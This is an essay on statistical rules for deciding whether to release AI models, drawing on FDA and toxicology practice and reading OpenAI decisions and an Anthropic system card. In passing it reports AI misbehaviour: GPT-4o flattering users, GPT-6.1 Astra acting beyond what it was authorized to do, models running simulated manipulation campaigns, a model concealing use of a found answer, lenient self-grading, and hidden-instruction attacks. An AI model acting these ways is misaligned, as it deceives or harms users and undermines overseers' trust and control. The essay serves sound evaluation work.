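| Trend toward more tumors at higher doses | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Treated group compared with controls | 0.01 | 0.05 |

These significance levels keep the chance of at least one false alarm across the whole set of studies at around 10%. The levels can be looser for rare tumors because chance seldom produces enough of them to give a significant result. With 50 animals in each group and no tumors among the controls, at least five treated animals must have the tumor for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the tumor normally occurs in 1% of animals, this happens by chance about once in 10,000 comparisons.

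A stricter proposal would count a tumor against the drug only if both the trend and the comparison reached these levels. In simulations, this rule produced far fewer false alarms but missed many more carcinogens.

An AI laboratory could likewise divide its allowed false alarms unequally. Suppose it wants to hold back only 5% of acceptable candidates and considers four of its 40 hazards especially serious. It could give those four tests a false-alarm rate of 1% each and divide the remaining 1% among the other 36. Compared with 30% under an equal division, the detection rate would rise to 56% for the four serious hazards and fall to 17% for the others.

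### When every test must clear the model

Suppose the laboratory instead has 40 rule-out tests, each with a 5% limit on wrong clearances, and releases a candidate only if all 40 clear it. No correction for multiple testing is necessary, as with any claim that requires every test to reject its null hypothesis.

If the candidate's harm rate is at or above the limit on some hazard, the 40 tests can't all clear it unless the test for that hazard does, so

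P(all 40 tests clear it) ≤ P(the test for that hazard clears it) ≤ 5%.

The argument works for any hazard, and it doesn't require the tests to be independent.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for buyers of manufactured goods. His example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. The nine measurements are of different kinds and probably correlated, so a realistic joint statistical model would be very difficult to build. The buyer doesn't need one, because he can test each property separately.

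Berger also showed that the 5% limit is exact under mild conditions. The risk is greatest when one property only just fails its standard and all the others are excellent, because a single wrong clearance is then enough to cause a wrong release. If two properties were exactly at their limits and their tests were independent, the chance of a wrong release would be only 0.25%.

Requiring a model to clear every test can block most safe models. If each of 40 independent tests clears a safe model 95% of the time, only 13% of safe models (0.95^40) clear all of them. To release 95% of safe models, the laboratory would need each test to clear a safe model 99.87% of the time.

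For the 400-prompt test, which clears a model at 3 or fewer harmful answers, the price depends on how far the model is below the 2% limit. Suppose all 40 tests have this design and the model has the same true harm rate on each:

| True harm rate | Chance of clearing one test | Chance of clearing all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | Practically zero |
| 0.5% | 86% | 0.2% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 97% |

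With 400 prompts per test, the laboratory would almost never release a model whose harm rate is half the allowed limit. To release such a model 80% of the time, it would need about 2,300 prompts per test.

Combining the same 40 results in a more sophisticated way would not help much. Berger cites a theorem by Erich Lehmann that applies under somewhat stricter conditions. It shows that, among rules that never reject a product for scoring better, no other rule with the same limit on wrong acceptances accepts good products more often.

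Drug regulators accept this loss of power when a drug has to show several effects. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a migraine drug, which a company can test for its effect on both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The company has to show both effects, each with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and doesn't correct for testing two. If the trial has 80% power for each effect and the two are independent, it has 64% power to show both. To raise that to 80%, the company needs about 90% power for each. FDA urges caution about requiring more than two such effects because of the loss of power. If a trial had to show 40 independent effects with 80% power for each, a drug that had all 40 would succeed in about one trial in 7,500.

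FDA also rejects loosening the limit for each effect to make up for the lost power. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) disagree in part in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*. They point out that if a drug has neither of two effects, independent tests at 2.5% would wrongly find both only 0.0625% of the time. Testing each at about 15.8% would raise that rate to 2.5% and give much more power.

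This calculation covers only drugs with neither effect. A drug that does nothing for nausea, but relieves headaches so well that the first test is certain to detect it, would win approval 15.8% of the time. With 40 rule-out tests and a combined error limit of 5%, the same reasoning would allow each test to clear a hazardous model 93% of the time, so a candidate with one hazard at its limit and excellent results elsewhere would pass all 40 tests at that same rate.

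### When one clearance is enough

The opposite rule is to release a model if it passes at least one test. An equivalent case at FDA is a drug for burns that could be approved for either speeding the closing of wounds or reducing scarring. Each additional effect tested gives a useless drug another chance of approval. Without correction, the false-positive rate rises from 2.5% for one effect to about 5% for two independent effects, 7% for three and 22% for ten, so FDA requires companies to control the overall rate.

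A laboratory that tests several snapshots of a model and releases whichever one clears the battery can end up with nearly the same rule as releasing a model if any one of its 40 hazard tests clears it, which no laboratory would announce as its policy. Suppose ten snapshots are each exactly at the limit on one hazard and excellent on everything else. Each has a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared, so if the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is cleared.

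*ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) handles a similar choice among artificial datasets meant to replace confidential ones. A dataset must meet every requirement, so the paper makes no correction across requirements. It does apply Holm's correction across datasets, because researchers may try many and keep the best. For ten snapshots, this correction would start the limit on wrong clearances at 0.5% instead of 5%, and the 400-prompt test would then clear a snapshot with at most 1 harmful answer instead of at most 3.

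They also warn that one good dataset doesn't show that the process behind it is reliable. Likewise, a snapshot that passes the battery is only weak evidence that the next snapshot from the same training method will pass.

Some results lead to separate decisions. In an example from Niehaus and colleagues, a regulator has trial results for men and for women. The result in men doesn't justify either approving or refusing the drug for women. An AI laboratory could release a model language by language in the same way, making each language available once the model passes the test for that language. The limit on the chance of a wrong release would then hold for each language without correcting for multiple tests, although the expected number of wrong releases would grow with the number of languages.

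Niehaus and colleagues argue against treating all these decisions as one large family, because FDA makes so many that at least one error is practically certain. If the agency tried to keep the chance of any error at 5%, it would almost never approve a new treatment.

A laboratory can leave tests that it runs only for research out of the count, as long as it doesn't later rely on one of them to justify the release. The FDA similarly requires no correction for exploratory measurements, because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions.

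### What a missed hazard costs

The usual 5% limit does not reflect how bad each error would be. A laboratory that can estimate this for both errors, even roughly, can calculate a threshold from the estimates.

Let h be the probability, given all the evidence, that the candidate has the hazard. If releasing a hazardous model costs M, releasing the candidate costs h × M on average. If needlessly delaying an acceptable model costs D, holding the candidate back costs (1 − h) × D on average. Releasing is no more costly than waiting when

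h × M ≤ (1 − h) × D,

which rearranges to

h/(1 − h) ≤ D/M.

The left side is the odds of a hazard after the test. The ratio L = M/D is how many times worse a missed hazard is than a needless delay. The laboratory should release the candidate only if the odds are no greater than 1/L.

If L is 100, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, or a probability just under 1%. With a base rate of 10%, the candidate's 15 harmful answers give odds of about 12 to 9 that its harm rate is 4% rather than 2%. This is more than 130 times too high. The table gives the highest count in 400 at which release would be justified, for the same two harm rates:

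| Cost ratio L | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 100 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The rule flags a model at 14 or more and passes it at 13 or fewer. At a base rate of 10%, that cutoff is right only if a missed hazard is between about 1.6 and 3.2 times as bad as a needless delay. A laboratory that considers missed hazards worse than that should use a lower cutoff, whereas Bonferroni's correction would raise it to 19.

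The cost ratio also determines how many prompts a model must answer without harm to justify its release. Kaur calculates this number for L = 100 and even odds before the test, comparing a given harm rate with half that rate. The laboratory needs at least 915 such prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Starting from odds of 1 to 9 would roughly halve these numbers.

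The calculation so far covers only one hazard, but a release exposes users to all of them, so the expected harms add up. At a base rate of 10%, a property that has passed its test still has a 2.3% chance of a hazard, so a candidate that passed all 40 tests would have 0.9 hazards on average. If each hazard did as much harm as 100 needless delays, releasing the candidate would do as much harm as about 91 delays on average. With the Bonferroni correction, a candidate that passed every test would have 2.9 hazards on average, because each pass would be weaker evidence. The number of tests matters to the decision because it affects how many hazards might remain, which is a reason to use better tests rather than more lenient ones.

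L should be higher for a model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent than for one that gets slightly too many facts about elections wrong. It is hardest to estimate for the rarest and worst harms. People may also disagree about it for reasons that statistics can't settle, since the laboratory bears much of the loss from a delay while the public bears most of the loss from a disaster. A laboratory that counted only its own losses would choose too low a ratio. But it could publish the ratio it used, and readers could then see how the decision would change if they used their own.

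### A sensitive screen and a strict confirmation

The cost rule allows only two choices, but a laboratory can usually also test further. Mahato and Dhungana use three verdicts for a dataset: validated, violation detected and unresolved. They stress that failing to validate a dataset is not evidence that it violates a requirement. Similarly, a candidate with 15 harmful answers is neither cleared nor clearly hazardous.

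In a *two-stage design*, the laboratory first runs a small screen that misses few hazards but may raise many false alarms. It then gives each flagged property a larger, stricter test, and only a flag from the second test stops the release.

Suppose the laboratory loosens each of its 40 screens to a false-alarm rate of 20%, which on the 400-prompt test means flagging at about 11 harmful answers instead of 14. The detection rate rises from 80% to 95%, but an acceptable candidate now triggers eight flags on average, so a rule that holds back any flagged candidate would be useless. The laboratory therefore retests each flagged property with about 1,100 fresh prompts and a false-alarm rate of 0.625%. An acceptable property fails both tests 0.20 × 0.00625 = 0.125% of the time, the same rate as under Bonferroni. Over 40 properties, the laboratory holds back at most 5% of acceptable candidates.

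If the second test also has a 95% detection rate, the two stages together detect 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of hazards. The laboratory would release a candidate with one hazard about 9% of the time, compared with 67% under the Bonferroni correction alone.

For an acceptable candidate, the first stage takes 16,000 prompts and the second about 9,000 on average. A single-stage design with the same error rates would need 1,200 prompts for every test, or 48,000 in all. The two-stage design needs far fewer because it collects extra data only where the first result is suspicious. The second stage must use fresh answers, and the laboratory has to fix both cutoffs in advance.

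Toxicologists arrived at a similar design after years of trouble with false alarms. They test chemicals for *genotoxicity*, or damage to genetic material, which can lead to cancer. FDA guidance recommends a battery of tests because no single test detects every relevant agent. In 2005, Kirkland and colleagues checked a battery of three tests, done in cells rather than animals, against a database of over 700 chemicals. According to the review *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, the battery detected 93% of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents. But about 80% of the 177 chemicals that do not cause cancer failed at least one test.

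Failing at least one of the three tests is therefore almost no evidence that a chemical is a carcinogen, because carcinogens do so only about 1.2 times as often as other chemicals. Passing all three is stronger evidence that a chemical is not a carcinogen, because other chemicals pass all three nearly three times as often as carcinogens do.

Chance explains few of these false alarms. Three independent tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would together have flagged only 14% of the harmless chemicals. The tests were reacting to things that don't cause cancer in a living animal, so a stricter significance level would not have removed most of the false alarms. Experts who met in 2006 to discuss the problem recommended better cells and lower maximum doses.

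Regulators also changed the battery. *Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites* (Fowler, Bearzatto and colleagues, 2024) reports that most now require only two of the three tests, one for mutations in bacteria and one for damage to chromosomes. The European Food Safety Authority recommends these two, with animal tests to follow up a positive result. The third test, for mutations in mammalian cells, remains mandatory for pesticide breakdown products that reach groundwater.

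Fowler and colleagues want to drop it there too. They collected 104 studies of 18 substances from eight companies. The third test was positive for 17 of the substances, although most had passed the other two, and the animal tests confirmed none of the positives. But the collection can't show how often the third test gives false alarms, because the companies had been asked for substances with a positive or unclear result on it. Most of the researchers work for pesticide makers, and only the first author saw all the data. Even if the sample had been random, 0 confirmed out of 17 would be compatible with up to 16% of such positives being real.

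The toxicologists' second stage is better than a rerun with more prompts in one respect: it uses a different method. If an AI laboratory's grader mistakes harmless chemistry for a recipe, a rerun with the same grader will repeat the mistake and seem to confirm the false alarm. Having experts read the answers, or attempt the task with the model's help, is slower but doesn't depend on the grader.

### Two decisions by OpenAI

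In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the update had done well on its standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because the other results were good.

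Good aggregate results can hide a problem of this kind. FDA discusses the same difficulty with *composite endpoints*, which combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one. A single test of the combined outcome needs no correction for multiple testing. But the result can mislead if the drug mostly affects the least important outcome, and the drug may even worsen a more important one. In one kidney trial, 52% of the events counted were doublings in the level of a substance in the blood, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. FDA therefore wants companies to report each outcome separately.

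A good result in the A/B test was also no evidence that the model didn't flatter users, however many took part. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model could be expected to do at least as well as an acceptable one.

The testers' doubts were weak evidence, but they concerned the actual problem. Suppose that one update in twenty has a serious behavioral problem, and that testers voice such doubts three times as often about updates that have one. Given the doubts, the odds of a problem would be 3 to 19, and delaying the update would have been the better choice if a bad release did more harm than about six needless delays. Under a two-stage design, the doubts would have counted as a flag, and OpenAI would have written a test for flattery before deciding. Under a rule that requires a clearance for every hazard on a list, OpenAI could not have released the update without such a test,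 if flattery was on the list.

This is easy to say in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the testers' false-alarm rate, meaning how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI later said it would treat behavioral problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

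A problem with one property was apparently enough to stop this release, as it would be under an any-flag rule or a rule that every test must clear the model. Correcting for the number of tests would be a poor reason to overrule such a finding. If the model repeatedly acted without permission, passing other tests doesn't change that. The statistical question is how often it would do so in ordinary use, and answering it requires the number of runs, the number of violations and a comparison with earlier models.

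Users soon discovered that the GPT-4o release was a mistake. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a mistake, the public may never find out, because people can't discover that a model is harmless if they never use it. A laboratory that learned only from its visible errors would overlook such needless delays. To estimate how often it holds back acceptable models, it has to keep testing some models after deciding not to release them.

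### What frameworks and law require

The major laboratories publish safety frameworks that describe how test results lead to decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two stages. In the first, crossing a preset threshold on automated evaluations indicates that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. In the second, "deep dives", such as red-teaming by experts or studies by outside evaluators, provide further evidence. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning" evaluations with an alert threshold that is meant to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. This is the kind of safety margin that Jiang and Yang recommend for factories.

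Neither document sets a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum detection rate for these evaluations, or explains how to allow for the number of tests. People make the final judgment by weighing all the evidence. They can therefore consider things that no formula covers, such as the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but outsiders can't calculate how often the process would miss a hazard.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, and to include a safety margin for the uncertainty in their assessments. Their evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, with *internal validity* (the result is sound for the conditions tested), *external validity*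 (it carries over to conditions outside the test) and *reproducibility*.

These requirements are relevant to statistical error, since a test with 20 prompts could hardly support a claim about rare harms. But the Code doesn't specify acceptable error rates. FDA tells a drug company that the chance of a false claim of benefit should be no more than 2.5% and that the company must list its main measurements before the trial. A company that signs the Code has to choose its own equivalents. To let others check its choices, it would have to publish which tests can stop a release, how large a hazard each test can detect and with what probability, and the rule for making the decision from the results.

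## A worked reading of published results: Claude Mythos 5.1

The 40 tests in the running example had known error rates and a count for every result. Most results in a real system card have neither, so an outsider has to judge how much the missing numbers matter. This section applies the same steps to Anthropic's September 1, 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 to show how much they can establish from published results.

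### Four tests against four marks

Anthropic ran four automated tests of whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. For each test, Anthropic names a score it would consider notable.

| Test | Score | Mark | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
| Virology task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
| Virology knowledge | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average | Yes |
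| Ten-target test | 1 of 10 targets | All 10 targets | No |

Anthropic had published the same marks in its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, so it did not choose them after seeing these scores. But the marks are fixed scores with no stated false-alarm rate.

Whether 0.81 differs from 0.80 depends on how many times Anthropic ran the task and how much the score varied, and the text gives neither. Suppose the score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. An average of 0.81 would then be significantly above 0.80 only after about 270 runs, while an average of 0.87 would need about eight. With half that standard deviation, 0.81 would still need about 70 runs. The sensible reading of 0.81 is "about 0.80", because a rerun could easily fall below 0.80.

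Older models' scores are also a reason for some caution about the 0.87. On the same task, Anthropic reported 0.89 for Opus 4.8 and 0.94 for Claude Mythos Preview, although it considers Mythos 5.1 generally more capable than its earlier models. The new model's score is 0.07 above the mark but also 0.07 below that of a model it should have matched. The drop might be due to chance or to the use of a different version of the model.

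Chance is very unlikely to explain the knowledge score, because even on a test of only 20 questions, a model at the experts' average would get 12 or more right about 3 times in 10,000. The flag is good evidence that Mythos 5.1 beats that average, but every other recent model whose score Anthropic gives beat it too. Small differences between the models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the test software, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

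The ten-target test has a very demanding mark. A model that succeeded on each target 90% of the time would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time, so missing the mark is weak evidence by itself. A count of 1 is much stronger evidence than 9 would have been. If the targets were independent trials, a count of 1 would put the success rate below about 39%. But Anthropic doubts the automatic grader, which may reject approaches that would work and accept solutions that would not. Because of these possible errors, the result is not convincing as either a flag or a pass.

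The test also has a higher level of concern, which Anthropic defined in May as success against every screening method for at least one target. In September, Anthropic required that success for all ten targets. The change may only correct the wording, but success on a single target could have counted as high concern under the May definition and can't under the September one.

### When no score would change the decision

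The model crossed three of the four marks. There are no p-values to correct for the number of tests, and the decision about protections did not depend on the outcome. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as past this threshold, which it calls CB-1, and it gave Mythos 5.1 the same protections. It concludes from the four tests only that the model "may cross" the threshold.

Suppose Anthropic had been 90% sure beforehand that the model was past CB-1. Results that favored this by 10 to 1 would have raised that to 99%, and results that favored the opposite by 10 to 1 would have lowered it to 47%, which is still far too high to remove protections against a biological weapon. Since the safeguards are in place regardless, a false alarm on these tests does almost no harm, and correcting for the number of tests would have no benefit.

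The harder decision was whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2, the threshold for models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic decided that it does not, although the model had crossed marks on both automated tests relevant to CB-2. On one of these tests, the model's average over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on both scores that have a mark.

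Anthropic calls these tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, and it had used the same words in May, so the reason for discounting a flag was public before the run. A model may have an ability that is necessary for developing new weapons and still lack something else it needs. This reason applies less to a pass, because a model that lacks a necessary ability is probably below the threshold.

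The verdict rested mainly on the judgments of people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, that it accepted weak plans, and that it made mistakes only specialists would catch. Their numerical ratings add less evidence. Of three chemistry experts, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and the third scored it 0. None gave the top score, but with only three experts, that result is compatible with up to 63% of such experts giving it.

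### An influence test that could not confirm its own flag

Anthropic also tests whether a model could run an online influence campaign by itself. It uses versions of its models with reduced safety training and gives each model eight attempts at two simulated campaigns at the hardest level. These are the median scores out of 32:

| Model | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
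| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two levels of manipulation risk, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. A Tier 2 model can run deceptive campaigns with less than 10% human oversight, and can win people's trust, exploit it and change their beliefs over the long term.

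Anthropic does not say where the range begins, so readers can't tell how far inside it the model scored. It also does not give the eight separate scores. Still, a median of 29.5 means that at least four of the eight attempts scored 29.5 or more, so the result was not due to one lucky run. If all four models were equally able and the campaigns were independent, Mythos 5.1 would come first in both one time in sixteen.

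Anthropic gives two reasons for not counting the result as proof of Tier 2. One is that the test appears saturated, meaning the model scored at or near the highest level the simulation can measure. A ceiling hides how far a strong model is above the threshold, but it does not raise a weak model's score. Saturation therefore weakens the flag only if models below Tier 2 also reach the ceiling, and the earlier models scored 2.5 to 11 points lower. This reason can never discount a pass, because a passing score is low and so nowhere near the ceiling.

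The other, better reason is that the model was manipulating users simulated by Claude, while Tier 2 depends partly on how real people respond. It also applies to passing scores, because a model that fails to manipulate simulated users might still manipulate real people. Anyone who discounts a score of 28.5 for this reason should also discount a score of 20.

The simulated users were part of the test design Anthropic introduced with Opus 5, so it could have announced in advance that no score would be enough to establish Tier 2. The Mythos 5.1 card doesn't say whether it did, so an outsider can't rule out that Anthropic raised the standard of proof after seeing the score.

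Reporting the result as inconclusive is still more honest than reporting a pass. In a two-stage design, a flag like this would lead to a stricter test before release, but that test does not exist yet. Anthropic says it is developing one and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime. It also reports that the fully trained model refused to take part in these campaigns. The release therefore depended on the refusals, and how often they fail under attack matters more to users than whether the right score was 28 or 30.

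### One regression among sixty measures

Anthropic's automated behavioral audit puts each model through about 4,100 simulated sessions. One AI model probes the model under test, and another scores its behavior. The published charts cover 60 measures, each with 95% intervals. On the broadest measure, misaligned behavior, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5.

This many sessions can reveal very small differences. If session scores had a standard deviation of 2 points on the ten-point scale, a difference of about 0.09 points between two models would be statistically significant, so a slight regression can be real but too small to matter. The exact threshold depends on how much the two sessions run on most scenarios resemble each other, and on how much using the same scenarios for both models reduces noise.

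Running more sessions would not remove any bias in the judge, Mythos 5. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades a transcript about 0.1 points more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. It found no clear bias of this kind in Mythos 5, but a bias of that size would be as large as the differences the audit can detect.

If two models behaved identically, about 3 of the 60 measures would differ significantly by chance, and half of those differences would count against the new model. A reported difference on one of the narrower measures, such as Mythos 5.1 being more moralizing than Mythos 5, may therefore be due to chance. The claim about misaligned behavior needs no correction for the number of measures if Anthropic always treats that measure as its main one.

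The choice of comparison matters more. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 but better than Sonnet 5 and its direct predecessor, Mythos 5. A laboratory that chose the comparison after seeing the results could report either a regression or an improvement. Anthropic reports both, with the regression first.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic sets several differences aside as noise, including one in the new model's favor. In tests where attackers hide instructions on a computer screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, the version for general use, compared with 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. If both models were equally vulnerable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time, so Anthropic is right to treat the difference as noise. The order also reverses if we count scenarios instead of attempts. The attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and they succeeded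 at least once in two scenarios against Fable 5.1 but in only one against Opus 5.

Anthropic was equally careful with a reassuring result on one of the CB-2 tests. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 in two of five conditions. Staff examined the models' reasoning and concluded that the lower scores did not show a loss of dangerous ability.

It was less even-handed about a test of whether models admit to using an answer they found lying around in the code. Mythos 5.1 kept quiet 70.1% of the time, more often than three earlier models and less often than three others. Anthropic notes that the three unfavorable differences are not statistically significant, but attaches no such warning to the favorable ones. (Its summary does call the rate "significantly lower" than that of Opus 5.)

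It also left out one result altogether. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the alignment section, and the review mentioned a borderline audit observation about sensitive content that the draft omitted. Anthropic replied that the observation was within noise. A result within noise shouldn't be called a problem, but it is still worth publishing, because readers need to see all the borderline results to work out how many to expect by chance.

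### Discounted results in the Opus 4.8 card

In May, a similar judgment led Anthropic to give Opus 4.8 only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons and skip the sessions with human experts. Anthropic reasoned that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. Yet Opus 4.8 had outperformed Mythos Preview on two tests. It succeeded on 7 targets in the ten-target test, where Mythos Preview succeeded on none, and it scored 0.786 against 0.768 on a prediction task. Anthropic decided that neither result showed a material increase in danger.

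The other scores support that decision. Of the 21 scores that Anthropic lists for both models, Opus 4.8 was lower on 16, tied on three and higher on two. Requiring human tests whenever a model beats its predecessor on any dangerous ability, on the grounds that it has advanced the frontier there, is too strict as a general rule, because a model exactly as able as its predecessor would score higher on about half of the untied evaluations. But a laboratory that wants a looser rule should state beforehand how many wins, or how large a win, would trigger the human tests.

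The prediction result is weak evidence of an advance. Each score is an average of eight attempts, and a gap of 0.018 would be significant only if the standard deviation between attempts were below about 0.017. Mythos Preview was also well ahead on the task's three other scores.

Chance is a less likely explanation for 7 against 0. If the two models were equally able, all seven targets on which they differed would favor the same model only 1.6% of the time. Anthropic attributes the result to the grading script, which it believes wrongly penalized a reasonable approach chosen by Mythos Preview.

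If so, the comparison is little evidence of progress, but the 7 of 10 is still a valid result for Opus 4.8. The 0 for Mythos Preview has to be discarded because it was too reassuring. Anthropic could have regraded the older model's answers and published the new count. Instead, it says that it does not rely on this test for decisions about thresholds and has put its effort into better CB-2 tests. Not relying on the test is fair, since Anthropic then discounts passes as much as flags.

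The September card handles the same test better. In it, Anthropic describes grading errors in both directions, does not present a result of 1 of 10 as proof of safety, and says it intends to drop the test.

Anthropic also reworded the CB-2 threshold between its assessments of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new version covers models that can substitute for scarce experts, and it counts weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments work under both versions. But the new threshold is harder to meet in one respect, since a model can help a great deal without replacing an expert, and easier in another, since less destructive weapons now count, so a verdict under one version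 may not hold under the other.

### What an outsider needs to see

Readers can sometimes work out unreported counts with arithmetic. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.67% of 300 harmful requests about elections, plus or minus 0.66%, which is consistent with one harmful answer. The margin extends above 100%, a known fault of the bell-curve formula, and the exact interval for the harm rate is 0.01% to 1.8%. Four other Claude models scored 100% with no margin, but a clean result on 300 prompts is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 1%, so the test shows no difference between the models.

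Such repairs are possible only when the laboratory publishes enough detail. In July 2026, Kaur proposed a 22-field reporting template that a laboratory would complete for each model and type of harm before using a clean result in an argument for safety. The laboratory would report the exact number of trials and harmful outputs, what counts as a trial, the correlation within clusters and the resulting intervals. It would also state the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, fixed in advance, and how often the test succeeds on dangerous and on acceptable models. The last fields include the strongest claim the result supports.

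A flag needs nearly all of the same information, but the template covers one result at a time, so it leaves out how many other tests the laboratory ran, how often it reran this one and how it combined the results. Kaur separately recommends that laboratories register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before deciding on a release.

| What readers need | In Kaur's template? | In the Mythos 5.1 results above |
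|---|---|---|
| All tests run | No | 60 audit measures charted, one observation left out |
| Counts | Yes | Given for the screen attacks, not for the virology tasks |
| Unit of analysis | Yes | Attempts and scenarios both given for the screen attacks |
| Intervals | Yes | Charted for the audit, not given for the influence medians |
| Thresholds and when they were set | Partly | Main weapons marks unchanged since May, no starting score for Tier 2 |
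| Reruns and model versions | No | Several scores from an earlier version, without saying which |
| Decision rule | Partly | No rule for combining scores into a verdict |

The entry on model versions hides a contradiction. Anthropic writes in one place that it ran all the evaluations in the catastrophic risks section on the final snapshot, and in another that several of the weapons scores came from an earlier snapshot without safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell whether 0.81 describes the released model.

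Most of the missing items would take little space to report. For the influence test, Anthropic would need to add the 16 separate scores, the score at which the Tier 2 range begins, the date it set that score, and what it had planned to do if a model reached it.
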